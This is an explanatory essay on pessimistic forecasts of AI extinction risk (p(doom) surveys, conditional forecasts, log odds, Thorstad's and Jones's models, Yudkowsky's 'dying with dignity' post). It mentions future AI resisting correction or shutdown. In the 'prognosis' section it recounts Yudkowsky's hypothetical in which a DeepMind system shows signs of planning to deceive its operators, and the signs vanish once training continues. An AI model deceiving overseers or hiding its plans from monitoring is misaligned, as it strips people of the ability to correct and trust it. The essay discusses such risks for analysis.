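# How pessimistic forecasts of AI risk should shape what people do

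## What a pessimistic forecast says and what it leaves open

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The worry is mostly about systems nobody has built yet, which would outperform people at nearly every task, work towards aims their makers did not intend, and be able to resist attempts to correct them or switch them off. The technical side of the problem is called alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and were not clearly on track to get one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he rates the risk from present models as low.

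People in the field often summarize their view of the danger as p(doom), their probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. According to eWeek's *AI p(doom) Debate*, the phrase was once treated as a dark joke. By the autumn of 2026, newspapers were printing the figures, some of them above 50%. Such a figure alone gives little help to someone who takes it seriously and has to decide what to do.

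### Which event, and by when

Two people who both answer "10%" may have different disasters in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, gives more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses as examples of a "catastrophic" outcome, which is far short of extinction. In permanent disempowerment, people survive but lose control of their future for good. Some definitions count any future in which humanity falls short of its full potential. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* pointed out that estimates should be especially high under this last definition, because humans are unlikely to set things up perfectly in any case.

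The period a forecast covers matters as much. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the remark in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* gives his estimate as 10 to 20% over a few decades, and says he calls it a gut feeling rather than a calculation. The two figures are compatible, since a longer period leaves more time for a catastrophe.

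A forecast's time period can also change when others repeat it. Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", or by about 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly in the body, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which would end about six years earlier.

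### Estimates from high to low

Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of human extinction from AI in less than ten years above 50%. He does not regard it as inevitable, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, which drew on an October 2026 interview with him. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts them at no less than 10%, a figure he himself finds absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes Irving's and Nanda's estimates from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it did not pick a representative sample.

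Some serious people give low estimates too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, at under 0.01%, without a date. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that produced an estimate near 3% for human extinction from AI this century. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, argued that an AI system would need four capabilities to threaten extinction and that the threat would build slowly enough for people to respond.

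People who give journalists a probability estimate tend to have strong views, so surveys are a useful corrective. The best-known series, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, was run by the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reproduces the central question from the 2023 round, in which respondents estimated how likely it is that future progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question specified no time period or condition. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

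AI Impacts conducted its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. But the lower quartile was only 1%, according to a chart discussed in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

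These numbers may be skewed by who answered. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about one in ten replied; after removing people invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues where the sample came from. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to answer it because, he told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the published medians are biased upward, but nobody knows how many did. The objection matters less for the spread of answers, because even among respondents, one large group thinks the danger remote and another puts it above one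 in six.

Asking a chatbot will not settle the matter either. Kauk asked 241 language models the same question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the answers probably echo published polls and other human writing, and so suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

### "If nothing changes" and "all things considered"

The condition is the part of a forecast that people most often leave out when they repeat it. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of human extinction over the next century at 99.9% "unless humanity fundamentally changes course". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the same 99.9% beside his name without the condition. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*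 (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

A conditional forecast of this kind describes one branch of the future. An unconditional one, "all things considered", averages over the branches and weights each by how likely it is. With only two branches, and with the vertical bar standing for "given", the sum is:

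P(doom) = P(slowdown) × P(doom | slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(doom | no slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of doom at 70% without a slowdown and, for illustration, 20% with one. If she thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, her overall figure is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 50%. A colleague who shares her view of the technology but thinks a slowdown is 90% likely arrives at 25%. In a newspaper, they would look like a pessimist and a moderate, although they disagree only about the political question of whether a slowdown will happen.

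A low unconditional forecast of AI risk is not an argument against precautions, because it may already assume that precautions will be taken. Readers of Hanania made this point in reply to him, noting that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their optimism as a reason for governments to stay out. Someone who hears "99.9%" and concludes that nothing can help makes a similar mistake, by reading a warning about the present course as a prediction about every possible course.

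It is hard to measure how much a condition in a question changes people's answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, with an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. But the audience members had chosen to attend an event on the subject, ticked ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so the added word may explain much or very little of the gap.

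### What a decision needs besides the forecast

Suppose two officials both put the probability of human extinction this century at 60%. One believes a treaty to halt AI development would lower the risk to 30%, while the other believes it would drive the work into secret military laboratories and raise the risk to 65%. They should take opposite positions on the treaty even though they have the same p(doom).

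The standard way to set this out compares survival with the action and without it. An action is worth taking if

[P(survival | action) − P(survival | no action)] × value of survival > cost of the action

where the cost includes whatever the same money, time and trust could have achieved elsewhere. The headline p(doom) does not appear in the formula. It matters indirectly, because it limits how much an action can add: someone who already puts survival at 95% cannot raise it by more than five points. Everything else has to come from other knowledge. A forecaster may know a great deal about machine learning and have no special insight into whether treaties hold.

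The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came closer than most to forecasting risk both with and without action, but for disasters far smaller than extinction. Assuming business as usual, they judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. With cost-effective mitigations in place, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%, as IDM reports.

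How much risk people will accept also depends on their values. Those who care mainly about people now alive may accept some risk of extinction for the sake of medical progress, while those who give great weight to future generations will accept much less. Such disagreements may partly explain why respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey split so evenly over speed. According to Portfolio, 34% said a faster global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

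The exact probability may matter more for some decisions than for others. One of Hanania's readers thought it made little difference whether the chance of extinction was 2% or 17%, since both warrant much the same policy, an effort to cut the risk by orders of magnitude. A commenter on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, an April 2022 post that urged readers to form their own estimate before acting, agreed that even 0.1% is ample cause for concern, but held that the difference between 10% and 90% is informative for personal choices such as a career. Both can be right. A government deciding whether to fund safety research at all has enough reason to do so at 2% or at 17%, but for a mathematical reason the level may matter a good deal to an individual choosing between strategies.

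### Log odds and the logistic success curve

Let p now stand for the probability of *survival*, so that p = 1 − p(doom). The odds of survival are p divided by 1 − p: a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With the natural logarithm, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), and solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The graph of this function is the logistic success curve. It is shaped like a stretched S, steep around 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. Its slope is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

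In base 2 the unit of log odds is the bit, and one more bit doubles the odds (an increase of ln 2, or about 0.69, in x). The effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting point:

| Survival before | Log odds in bits | Survival after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 | about 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | about 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
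| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | +3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | +6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

In the row for 1%, doubling the odds changes them from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 99), or about 1.98%. A bit of improvement (one doubling of the odds) adds 17 times as much probability at 50% as at 1%, and about 167 times as much as at 0.1%. When the starting probability is very low, doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability but leaves it close to zero. Going from 1% to an even chance takes more than six doublings, and from 0.1% about ten.

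Forecasts that look alike in a headline can therefore be far apart on the curve. Newspapers report Soares's p(doom) as "over 50%", which covers both 51%, where one more bit adds nearly as much as it ever does, and 99%, where it adds less than a percentage point. To decide where to put in effort, a person also needs to know how hard it is to gain a bit at each probability, which the curve does not show.

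### Stances towards a high risk

In another post of April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, proposed that people who expect humanity to lose should work for "dignity", by which he meant raising humanity's log odds of survival and not accepting death. Others prefer to look for "outs", a card-game term for unlikely developments that would still let the losing side win, so that they are ready if one occurs. A different approach is to work on the scenarios in which effort changes the outcome most, even if they are not the most likely. Some people doubt that survival depends on any one breakthrough and count on luck and the combined effect of many small improvements. Soares and those who share his view want governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI systems.

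## Whether a high risk makes effort pointless

Someone who comes to believe that AI will probably end humanity may conclude that there is no point in trying to prevent it. Spelled out, the argument from futility has three premises:

1. Failure is nearly certain.
2. One person's effort barely changes that.
3. Effort that barely changes the outcome is not worth making.

If all of these premises are true, no individual's effort is worth making, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

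### How certain is failure?

Most of the people whose forecasts cause the alarm do not think failure is nearly certain. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a writer describes asking people in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Only someone near the top of that range can argue that the risk makes effort pointless. Even a forecast of 99% does not support that argument if, like Yampolskiy's 99.9%, it holds only if humanity does not change course.

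A very high risk estimate may also reflect only a person's best model, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for secular solstice gatherings, Speyer warns against confusing such a figure with an overall estimate. Suppose a researcher's model of AI gives humanity a 0.1% chance of survival, but she is only 90% sure of the model and thinks the chance would be 30% if it is wrong. Her overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, about thirty times the model's figure.

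Yudkowsky would dispute the 30%. He expects to be wrong about many things, but thinks that being wrong about a hard engineering problem usually makes it harder to solve. For example, people who misunderstand rockets get an earlier explosion, not a better flight. That is a good reason to keep the figure for "the model is wrong" low, but it cannot eliminate the effect, because a survival estimate of 0.1% can rise much further than it can fall.

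### How much can one person change?

One person's effort almost always barely changes the odds, but this has little to do with how pessimistic the forecast is. If a thousand researchers together raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, each contributes a thousandth of a point on average. Someone who joins a large and promising campaign to eradicate a disease also barely changes its chance of success, yet few people would call that work futile.

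Individual contributions vary widely around the average. The thousandth researcher probably adds less than the tenth did, and some projects achieve nothing or do harm. So a particular person may be right to think she has little to offer. She would have to judge that from the state of the field and her own abilities, because she can't infer it from her p(doom).

### Is a small change worth the effort?

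The weakest premise is that effort is not worth making if it barely changes the outcome. Effort that raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points makes no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case humanity survives when it would otherwise have died out. The premise sounds plausible partly because "barely changes the outcome" wrongly suggests a slightly better result.

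People act on much smaller probabilities than that every day. Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million, and still thinks wearing a seatbelt is a good idea. Wearing one takes almost no effort, though, whereas work on AI risk can take up a career. The benefit of wearing a seatbelt also adds up over thousands of journeys, while humanity faces extinction only once.

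Acting on a small chance of success is harder to justify when the choice comes only once and means giving up something valuable. *On expected utility, part 2* considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and defends taking the chance even though it will probably save no one. The expected number of lives saved is ten. If you were one of the 1,001 people in danger but didn't know which, the safe option would give you about a 0.1% chance of rescue and the risky one about 1%, so you would want the rescuer to take the risk.

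### The expected-value reply

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short 2023 post (EU stands for expected utility), credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the argument that even if humanity is probably doomed, the expected value of trying hard to save it is still huge. The post compares this to saving a planetary civilization in expectation, though not a cosmic one. For example, if humanity's future could fill a billion planets, raising the chance of reaching it by one in a billion is worth one planet on average.

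The reply works without any such future. Suppose an effort raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points and only the 8 billion people now alive count:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected lives

If someone thinks humanity has only a 0.1% chance of survival, then by their estimate doubling that chance would save about 8 million lives in expectation, slightly more than the 7 million or so lost worldwide in the Covid-19 pandemic. Humanity would still almost certainly die out, but the doubling would be worth as much, in expectation, as preventing the pandemic.

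The post compares worrying about the part of the risk that nobody can change to worrying about sunk costs, which are money already spent that can't be recovered.

No single person is likely to double humanity's odds, however. Someone who supplies a thousandth of that doubling saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and someone who supplies a billionth saves 0.008. In the second case, the same years of work would almost certainly do more good elsewhere. The calculation shows that effort can be worthwhile even when failure is likely, but whether a particular person should work on AI risk depends on how much they can add and what else they could do.

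### Why the same progress counts for more near 50%

Even a large expected gain can be much smaller than what the same progress would have achieved at better odds, because the logistic success curve is steepest in the middle. One more bit is worth about 1.3 billion expected lives when the chance of survival is 50%, about 78 million at 1%, and the 8 million just mentioned at 0.1%.

Yudkowsky gives this as a reason for working harder at some times than at others. In April 2022 he wrote that he had fought hardest while survival looked about 50% likely, and had somewhat burned himself out. He did not regret it, but he had never meant to keep up that pace for good. Now that the odds looked far worse, he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard, though he still thought that fighting somewhat longer had some value.

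This is a sensible way to ration limited energy if each bit takes about the same effort to gain at every point on the curve, but the effort may vary. A neglected problem can offer easy progress that a crowded field has already used up, in which case the better time to work may be when few others are trying. It is also hard to know one's position on the curve while the work is going on.

The curve is also flat at the top, where survival is likely, so anyone who uses its flatness to defend giving up on a high risk would have to ignore a low one too. One more bit, which doubles the odds of survival, gains about 40 million expected lives if the risk of extinction is 1%, roughly half of what it gains if the risk is 99%. Hardly anyone thinks that a 1% chance of extinction should be left alone because the gain is so small.

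### Staking much on tiny probabilities

Multiplying a small chance by an enormous payoff can justify absurd actions. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, without evidence, to cause an unimaginable disaster if refused. He is almost certainly lying, but if the disaster is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth gives paying him a higher expected value than refusing.

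Critics have accused people who worry about AI of the same mistake, claiming that they care about a negligible risk only because extinction would be so bad. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* answers that a 10% chance of extinction is the kind of probability people reason about constantly. This answer is convincing for a forecaster who thinks disaster fairly likely, but less so for one who thinks it nearly inevitable, because for her the tiny probability is the chance of success. Speyer argues that if humanity's odds really are so low that we need logarithms to keep track of them, then appealing to how bright the future could be is the same fallacy in reverse.

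Some years before his post on dignity, Yudkowsky thought that anyone who planned a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff was almost certainly doomed in practice. But he did not object to donating a little money to a large project with a serious chance of success, even though each dollar adds very little probability, as it must in any big project that either succeeds or fails. The reasoning would be Pascalian if the whole project had only a tiny chance of working. By 2022 he was rounding humanity's chance of survival to 0%, which brought his own position uncomfortably close to the kind of reasoning he had rejected.

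How low a probability is too low to act on is a matter of judgement. At 1% or even 0.1%, it seems wrong to treat the survival of humanity like a mugger's bluff, because the estimate rests on some evidence and people insure against many events that are no more likely. Nobody can estimate a probability of one in a trillion well enough for multiplying it by the stakes to mean anything. Some people will refuse to make large sacrifices even when the small probability is well above that, for instance because they care more about their own children than about strangers. Expected utility theory cannot show that they are mistaken because, as *On expected utility, part 2* points out, it requires choices to be consistent but does not settle how much each outcome is worth.

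### Thorstad's challenge

So far, the value of survival has been a fixed quantity, such as 8 billion lives. But for people who care mostly about the long future, that value depends on how long humanity would last after surviving the present danger. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that pessimists tend to overlook this.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenges the combination of the view that existential risk this century is very high, say 20%, with the view that reducing it has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. People often assume that high estimates of existential risk strengthen the case for reducing it, as Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes.

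He begins with a simple model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century this is only 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is 999v.

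Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for what comes after, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

and the risk has cancelled out. With r = 20% and f = 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Those two percentage points are multiplied by a future worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. With r = 2%, the same 10% cut removes only 0.2 points, but the future it protects is worth 50v, and the gain is again 0.1v. The pessimist prevents more deaths this century, but most of the people she saves belong to a civilization that will soon be destroyed anyway.

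Thorstad considers several ways that reducing risk could be worth more to a pessimist. A 10% cut in this century's risk gains more if each century is worth more than the last, because the population grows or people live better. If that value grows linearly, the gain is 0.5v at a risk of 20% per century and 50v at 0.2%, so the optimist benefits a hundred times as much. Cutting the risk in every future century helps surprisingly little when the risk is high. At 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v.

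The argument from futility still fails. A gain of 0.1v is a tenth of the value of a century of human existence, and few projects of any kind achieve as much. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, and that some efforts may be cheap enough for their benefits to people alive today to justify them. But he denies that the long future automatically makes these efforts better than everything else. In his model, lowering this century's risk by a trillionth gains a trillionth of v, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

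### Why a "10% cut" is not equally easy everywhere

Thorstad's result is for cuts of the same proportion. Going from 20% to 10% may be much harder than going from 2% to 1%, although both halve the risk. He also compares cuts of equal percentage points and finds that this is worse for the pessimist, because the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher. In the simple model, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20%, but 0.5v when it is 2%.

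Comparing proportional cuts in risk becomes misleading when the risk is very high, as log odds show. A 10% cut multiplies the odds of survival by 1.11 if the risk starts at 2% and by 1.14 if it starts at 20%, so the two tasks are similar on this scale. But if the risk starts at 99%, a 10% cut lowers it to 89.1% and raises survival from 1% to 10.9%, which multiplies the odds by about twelve, a gain of about 3.6 bits. Nobody has shown that difficulty follows log odds. Still, a very pessimistic forecaster should not assume that a 10% cut is achievable just because it would be if the risk were low.

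### A time of perils

In the simple model, the risk is the same in every century. Many pessimists instead believe that humanity is in a time of perils, when the risk is high but will become very low if it survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilizations on many worlds might pass through such a time after inventing technologies powerful enough to destroy them.

If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards falls to a low level, Thorstad's formula for the gain becomes

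f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V(safe)

Here V(safe) is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. The left-hand term can never exceed v, so almost all of the gain comes from the right-hand one. In the earlier example, r = 20% and f = 10%. If the danger lasts one century and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, V(safe) is 999v. The left-hand term is 0.02v and the right-hand one is 0.1 × 0.2 × 999v = 19.98v, for a total of 20v, which is 200 times the gain in the simple model.

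The gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer or never falls as far. The figures below are for the same 10% cut. The top row is calculated from Thorstad's formula, and the other rows are his own figures.

| Length of the perilous period | Gain if later risk is 0.1% per century | Gain if later risk is 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20v | 2v |
| 2 centuries | 16v | 1.6v |
| 5 centuries | 8.3v | 0.9v |
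| 10 centuries | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad explains the pattern with a comparison. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long and happy life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

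When the danger lasts only one century, pessimism about that century no longer lowers the value of reducing the risk. In the example, cutting the risk by a tenth gains 2v if the risk is 2%, 20v if it is 20% and 90v if it is 90%. Cutting it by one percentage point gains 10v at all three levels. Pessimism about later centuries does make present effort less valuable. A forecaster who fears the next twenty years of AI, but expects a safe future if humanity survives them, can accept all of Thorstad's mathematics and still consider reducing the risk enormously important.

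### Does AI fit the pattern?

Thorstad discusses AI as one of the main dangers that pessimists fear, but he does not address the argument that AI might end the time of perils, which he thinks raises questions too difficult for a single paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that AI fits the time of perils better than other threats do. The risk of nuclear war accumulates for as long as countries have the weapons, but superintelligence may be a transition risk, which humanity faces while introducing the technology and leaves behind if the introduction goes well. Superintelligence may also be impossible to build, in which case it was never a danger. And a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all competitors might suppress other existential risks.

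There are good reasons to doubt this reply. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies, and later technologies will presumably be more powerful still. One well-behaved AI system does not guarantee that later ones will behave well, or that nobody will misuse it. Even according to the reply, some risk might persist unless a benign system gains a permanent advantage, which is close to what many people fear from AI.

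Thorstad thinks other routes to safety are weak. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence in control of Earth. He takes more seriously a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies grow rich, care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety, so that the risk rises for a time and then falls. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers of its own, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also be used to push one towards it.

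Effort can be worthwhile even if we aren't sure that the danger will pass. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk drops to 0.1% after this century and a 95% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. The expected gain from the 10% cut is 0.05 × 20v + 0.95 × 0.1v, or about 1.1v. That is eleven times the gain in the simple model, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. People who distrust small probabilities will distrust this result too, although 5% is not tiny. The result also depends heavily on the chance that the risk drops, which nobody knows how to estimate.

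### What a society should pay

The dispute over the distant future matters less if protecting people alive today is enough to justify the effort. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that it is enough, and that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that democratic governments could not adopt the argument from future generations, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

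In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value that United States agencies place on a life, about 10 million dollars. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's output per head. He also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

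In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which strikes at the end of a period of about ten years. She cares only about her own life. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of future life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of future life is measured in years of present consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of future life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so about 1.8% of income should go to reducing the risk.

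Jones then lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best level is 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and 23.2% if it starts at 2%. A higher risk therefore calls for more effort, unlike in Thorstad's simple model. This is because, as in the one-century case above, the danger comes once and the life that follows is equally valuable however likely the disaster was.

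The exact shares are unreliable. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the starting risk from a range of 0 to 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the runs. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him saying he cannot give the exact right number.

In Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. Making spending five times less effective than in the baseline is enough to bring the best amount down to zero. A high risk never does so by itself. But Jones separately picks the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove, whereas extreme pessimists usually have a high estimate because they think the problem is nearly impossible to solve. Someone who thinks the risk is 95% and that no amount of money or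 work would lower it has a real argument against spending. She would have to defend the second claim, because her estimate of 95% does not establish it.

Jones's result is about what a society should spend, but a selfish individual may reasonably spend nothing. Suppose a woman can raise everyone's chance of survival by one in a billion. At 10 million dollars per life, her own share of the benefit is worth one cent. At the same rate, the benefit to all 8 billion people is worth 80 million dollars. If she counts only herself, her effort is pointless whether p(doom) is 2% or 90%. Thorstad expects countries to underspend on safety for a similar reason, since even the largest bears only a fraction of the global risk and would prefer to leave the cost to others.

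## Working for dignity when survival looks unlikely

Someone can accept every calculation in favour of effort and still find it hard to work. Eight million expected lives do not feel like anything when the most likely result of a career is failure followed by extinction. Yudkowsky responded to this difficulty in a post on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022, which urged people who share his pessimism to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post drew more than 500 comments, and readers disagreed about whether he was calling for effort or giving up, and about how much of it was an April Fool's joke.

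### The prognosis

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares now leads. Yudkowsky began by admitting that MIRI had not solved alignment, and he did not expect anyone else to solve it in time. He saw no chance of success in the proposals of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and little in the work of Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks.

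Yudkowsky explained his doubts about Olah's research by imagining a scenario in which it goes fairly well. Someone at DeepMind uses it to examine a system in training and finds signs that the system may be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody can tell the managers what to do, because the research helps detect a dangerous plan but doesn't show how to build a system without one. The signs are inconclusive and rival companies are close behind, so the managers carry on, and the signs soon disappear. Yudkowsky thought more cautious managers would only delay the end. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stepped back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

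Most people who worked full-time on alignment were far less pessimistic. But Yudkowsky's advice is for people who believe this forecast or one close to it, and it could be good advice for them even if the forecast is wrong.

### A goal within reach

Yudkowsky rounded humanity's chance of survival to 0%, so he described doubling it as a change from 0% to 0%. People who work only for survival would therefore get almost no sense of progress. Mainly for emotional reasons, he suggested that they aim instead to make humanity's failure a little less disgraceful, which they could still expect to achieve.

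His examples compare worlds that all end in disaster. It would be bad if nobody tried to find out what an AI system intended, and better if researchers tried but failed because engineers had changed the system's format and there was no time to adapt the method. It would be better still if the researchers succeeded and warned the managers, who then found reasonable-sounding excuses to go ahead. He judged MIRI's work the same way. Before MIRI tried, nobody knew whether a serious effort would be enough to solve alignment, and he would have found it much sadder to die without knowing.

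Yudkowsky described dignity in terms of how humanity's tombstone would look, and he measured it in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity. He granted that with enough dignity humanity might not die, but warned readers not to count on this. He expected that a handful of projects would add a few bits, unforeseen bad news would make things worse, and then everyone would die.

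### Why dignity is also preparation

The definition also lets Yudkowsky argue that whatever earns dignity on the mainline, the course of events he thinks most likely, would prepare people to benefit if the problem turned out to be easier than he thinks. He expects most of the errors in his model of AI to make the problem harder, but one might make it easier. People could only take advantage of that if they already had the skills, the resources and an accurate picture of their situation.

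In a discussion MIRI published in November 2021, a participant asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect the field. He said that he didn't know, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only prepare for a "miracle", meaning a helpful surprise that contradicts his model. Among other things, he wanted a team that could run large machine-learning projects in secret with people it could trust. No such team seemed to exist, and he thought humanity might well need one to take advantage of a miracle.

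Some researchers outside MIRI felt abandoned by this. Yudkowsky seemed to think that nearly all their approaches would fail, but he had not told them whether to stop, change direction or join him. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, answered one such complaint with a list of things to do. He recommended building teams that can run first-rate experiments, so that they are ready if someone finds a promising method. He also suggested recruiting physicists who might see the problem differently, and listing in advance the more plausible surprises and the early evidence that would reveal each.

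The claim that working for dignity also prepares people to use a lucky break is convincing for general resources, such as skilled teams and honest communication, but less so for specialized work. A better method of reading neural networks may be of little use if the lucky break turns out to be a treaty. Someone choosing between projects still has to guess which lucky breaks are likely, and the goal of dignity doesn't help with that.

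### Neither resignation nor assisted dying

The post's first question is whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and abandoning a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky calls the idea ridiculous, because giving up would not raise humanity's log odds of survival. He regrets the likely death of his planet and thinks it would be undignified to pretend otherwise.

He objects to public displays of despair for the same reason. Someone who runs through the streets wailing about doom leads others to associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions, which would make an opportunity harder to use if one came. He also argues that dignity rules out betting on convenient assumptions, as well as lying or breaking moral rules for the cause.

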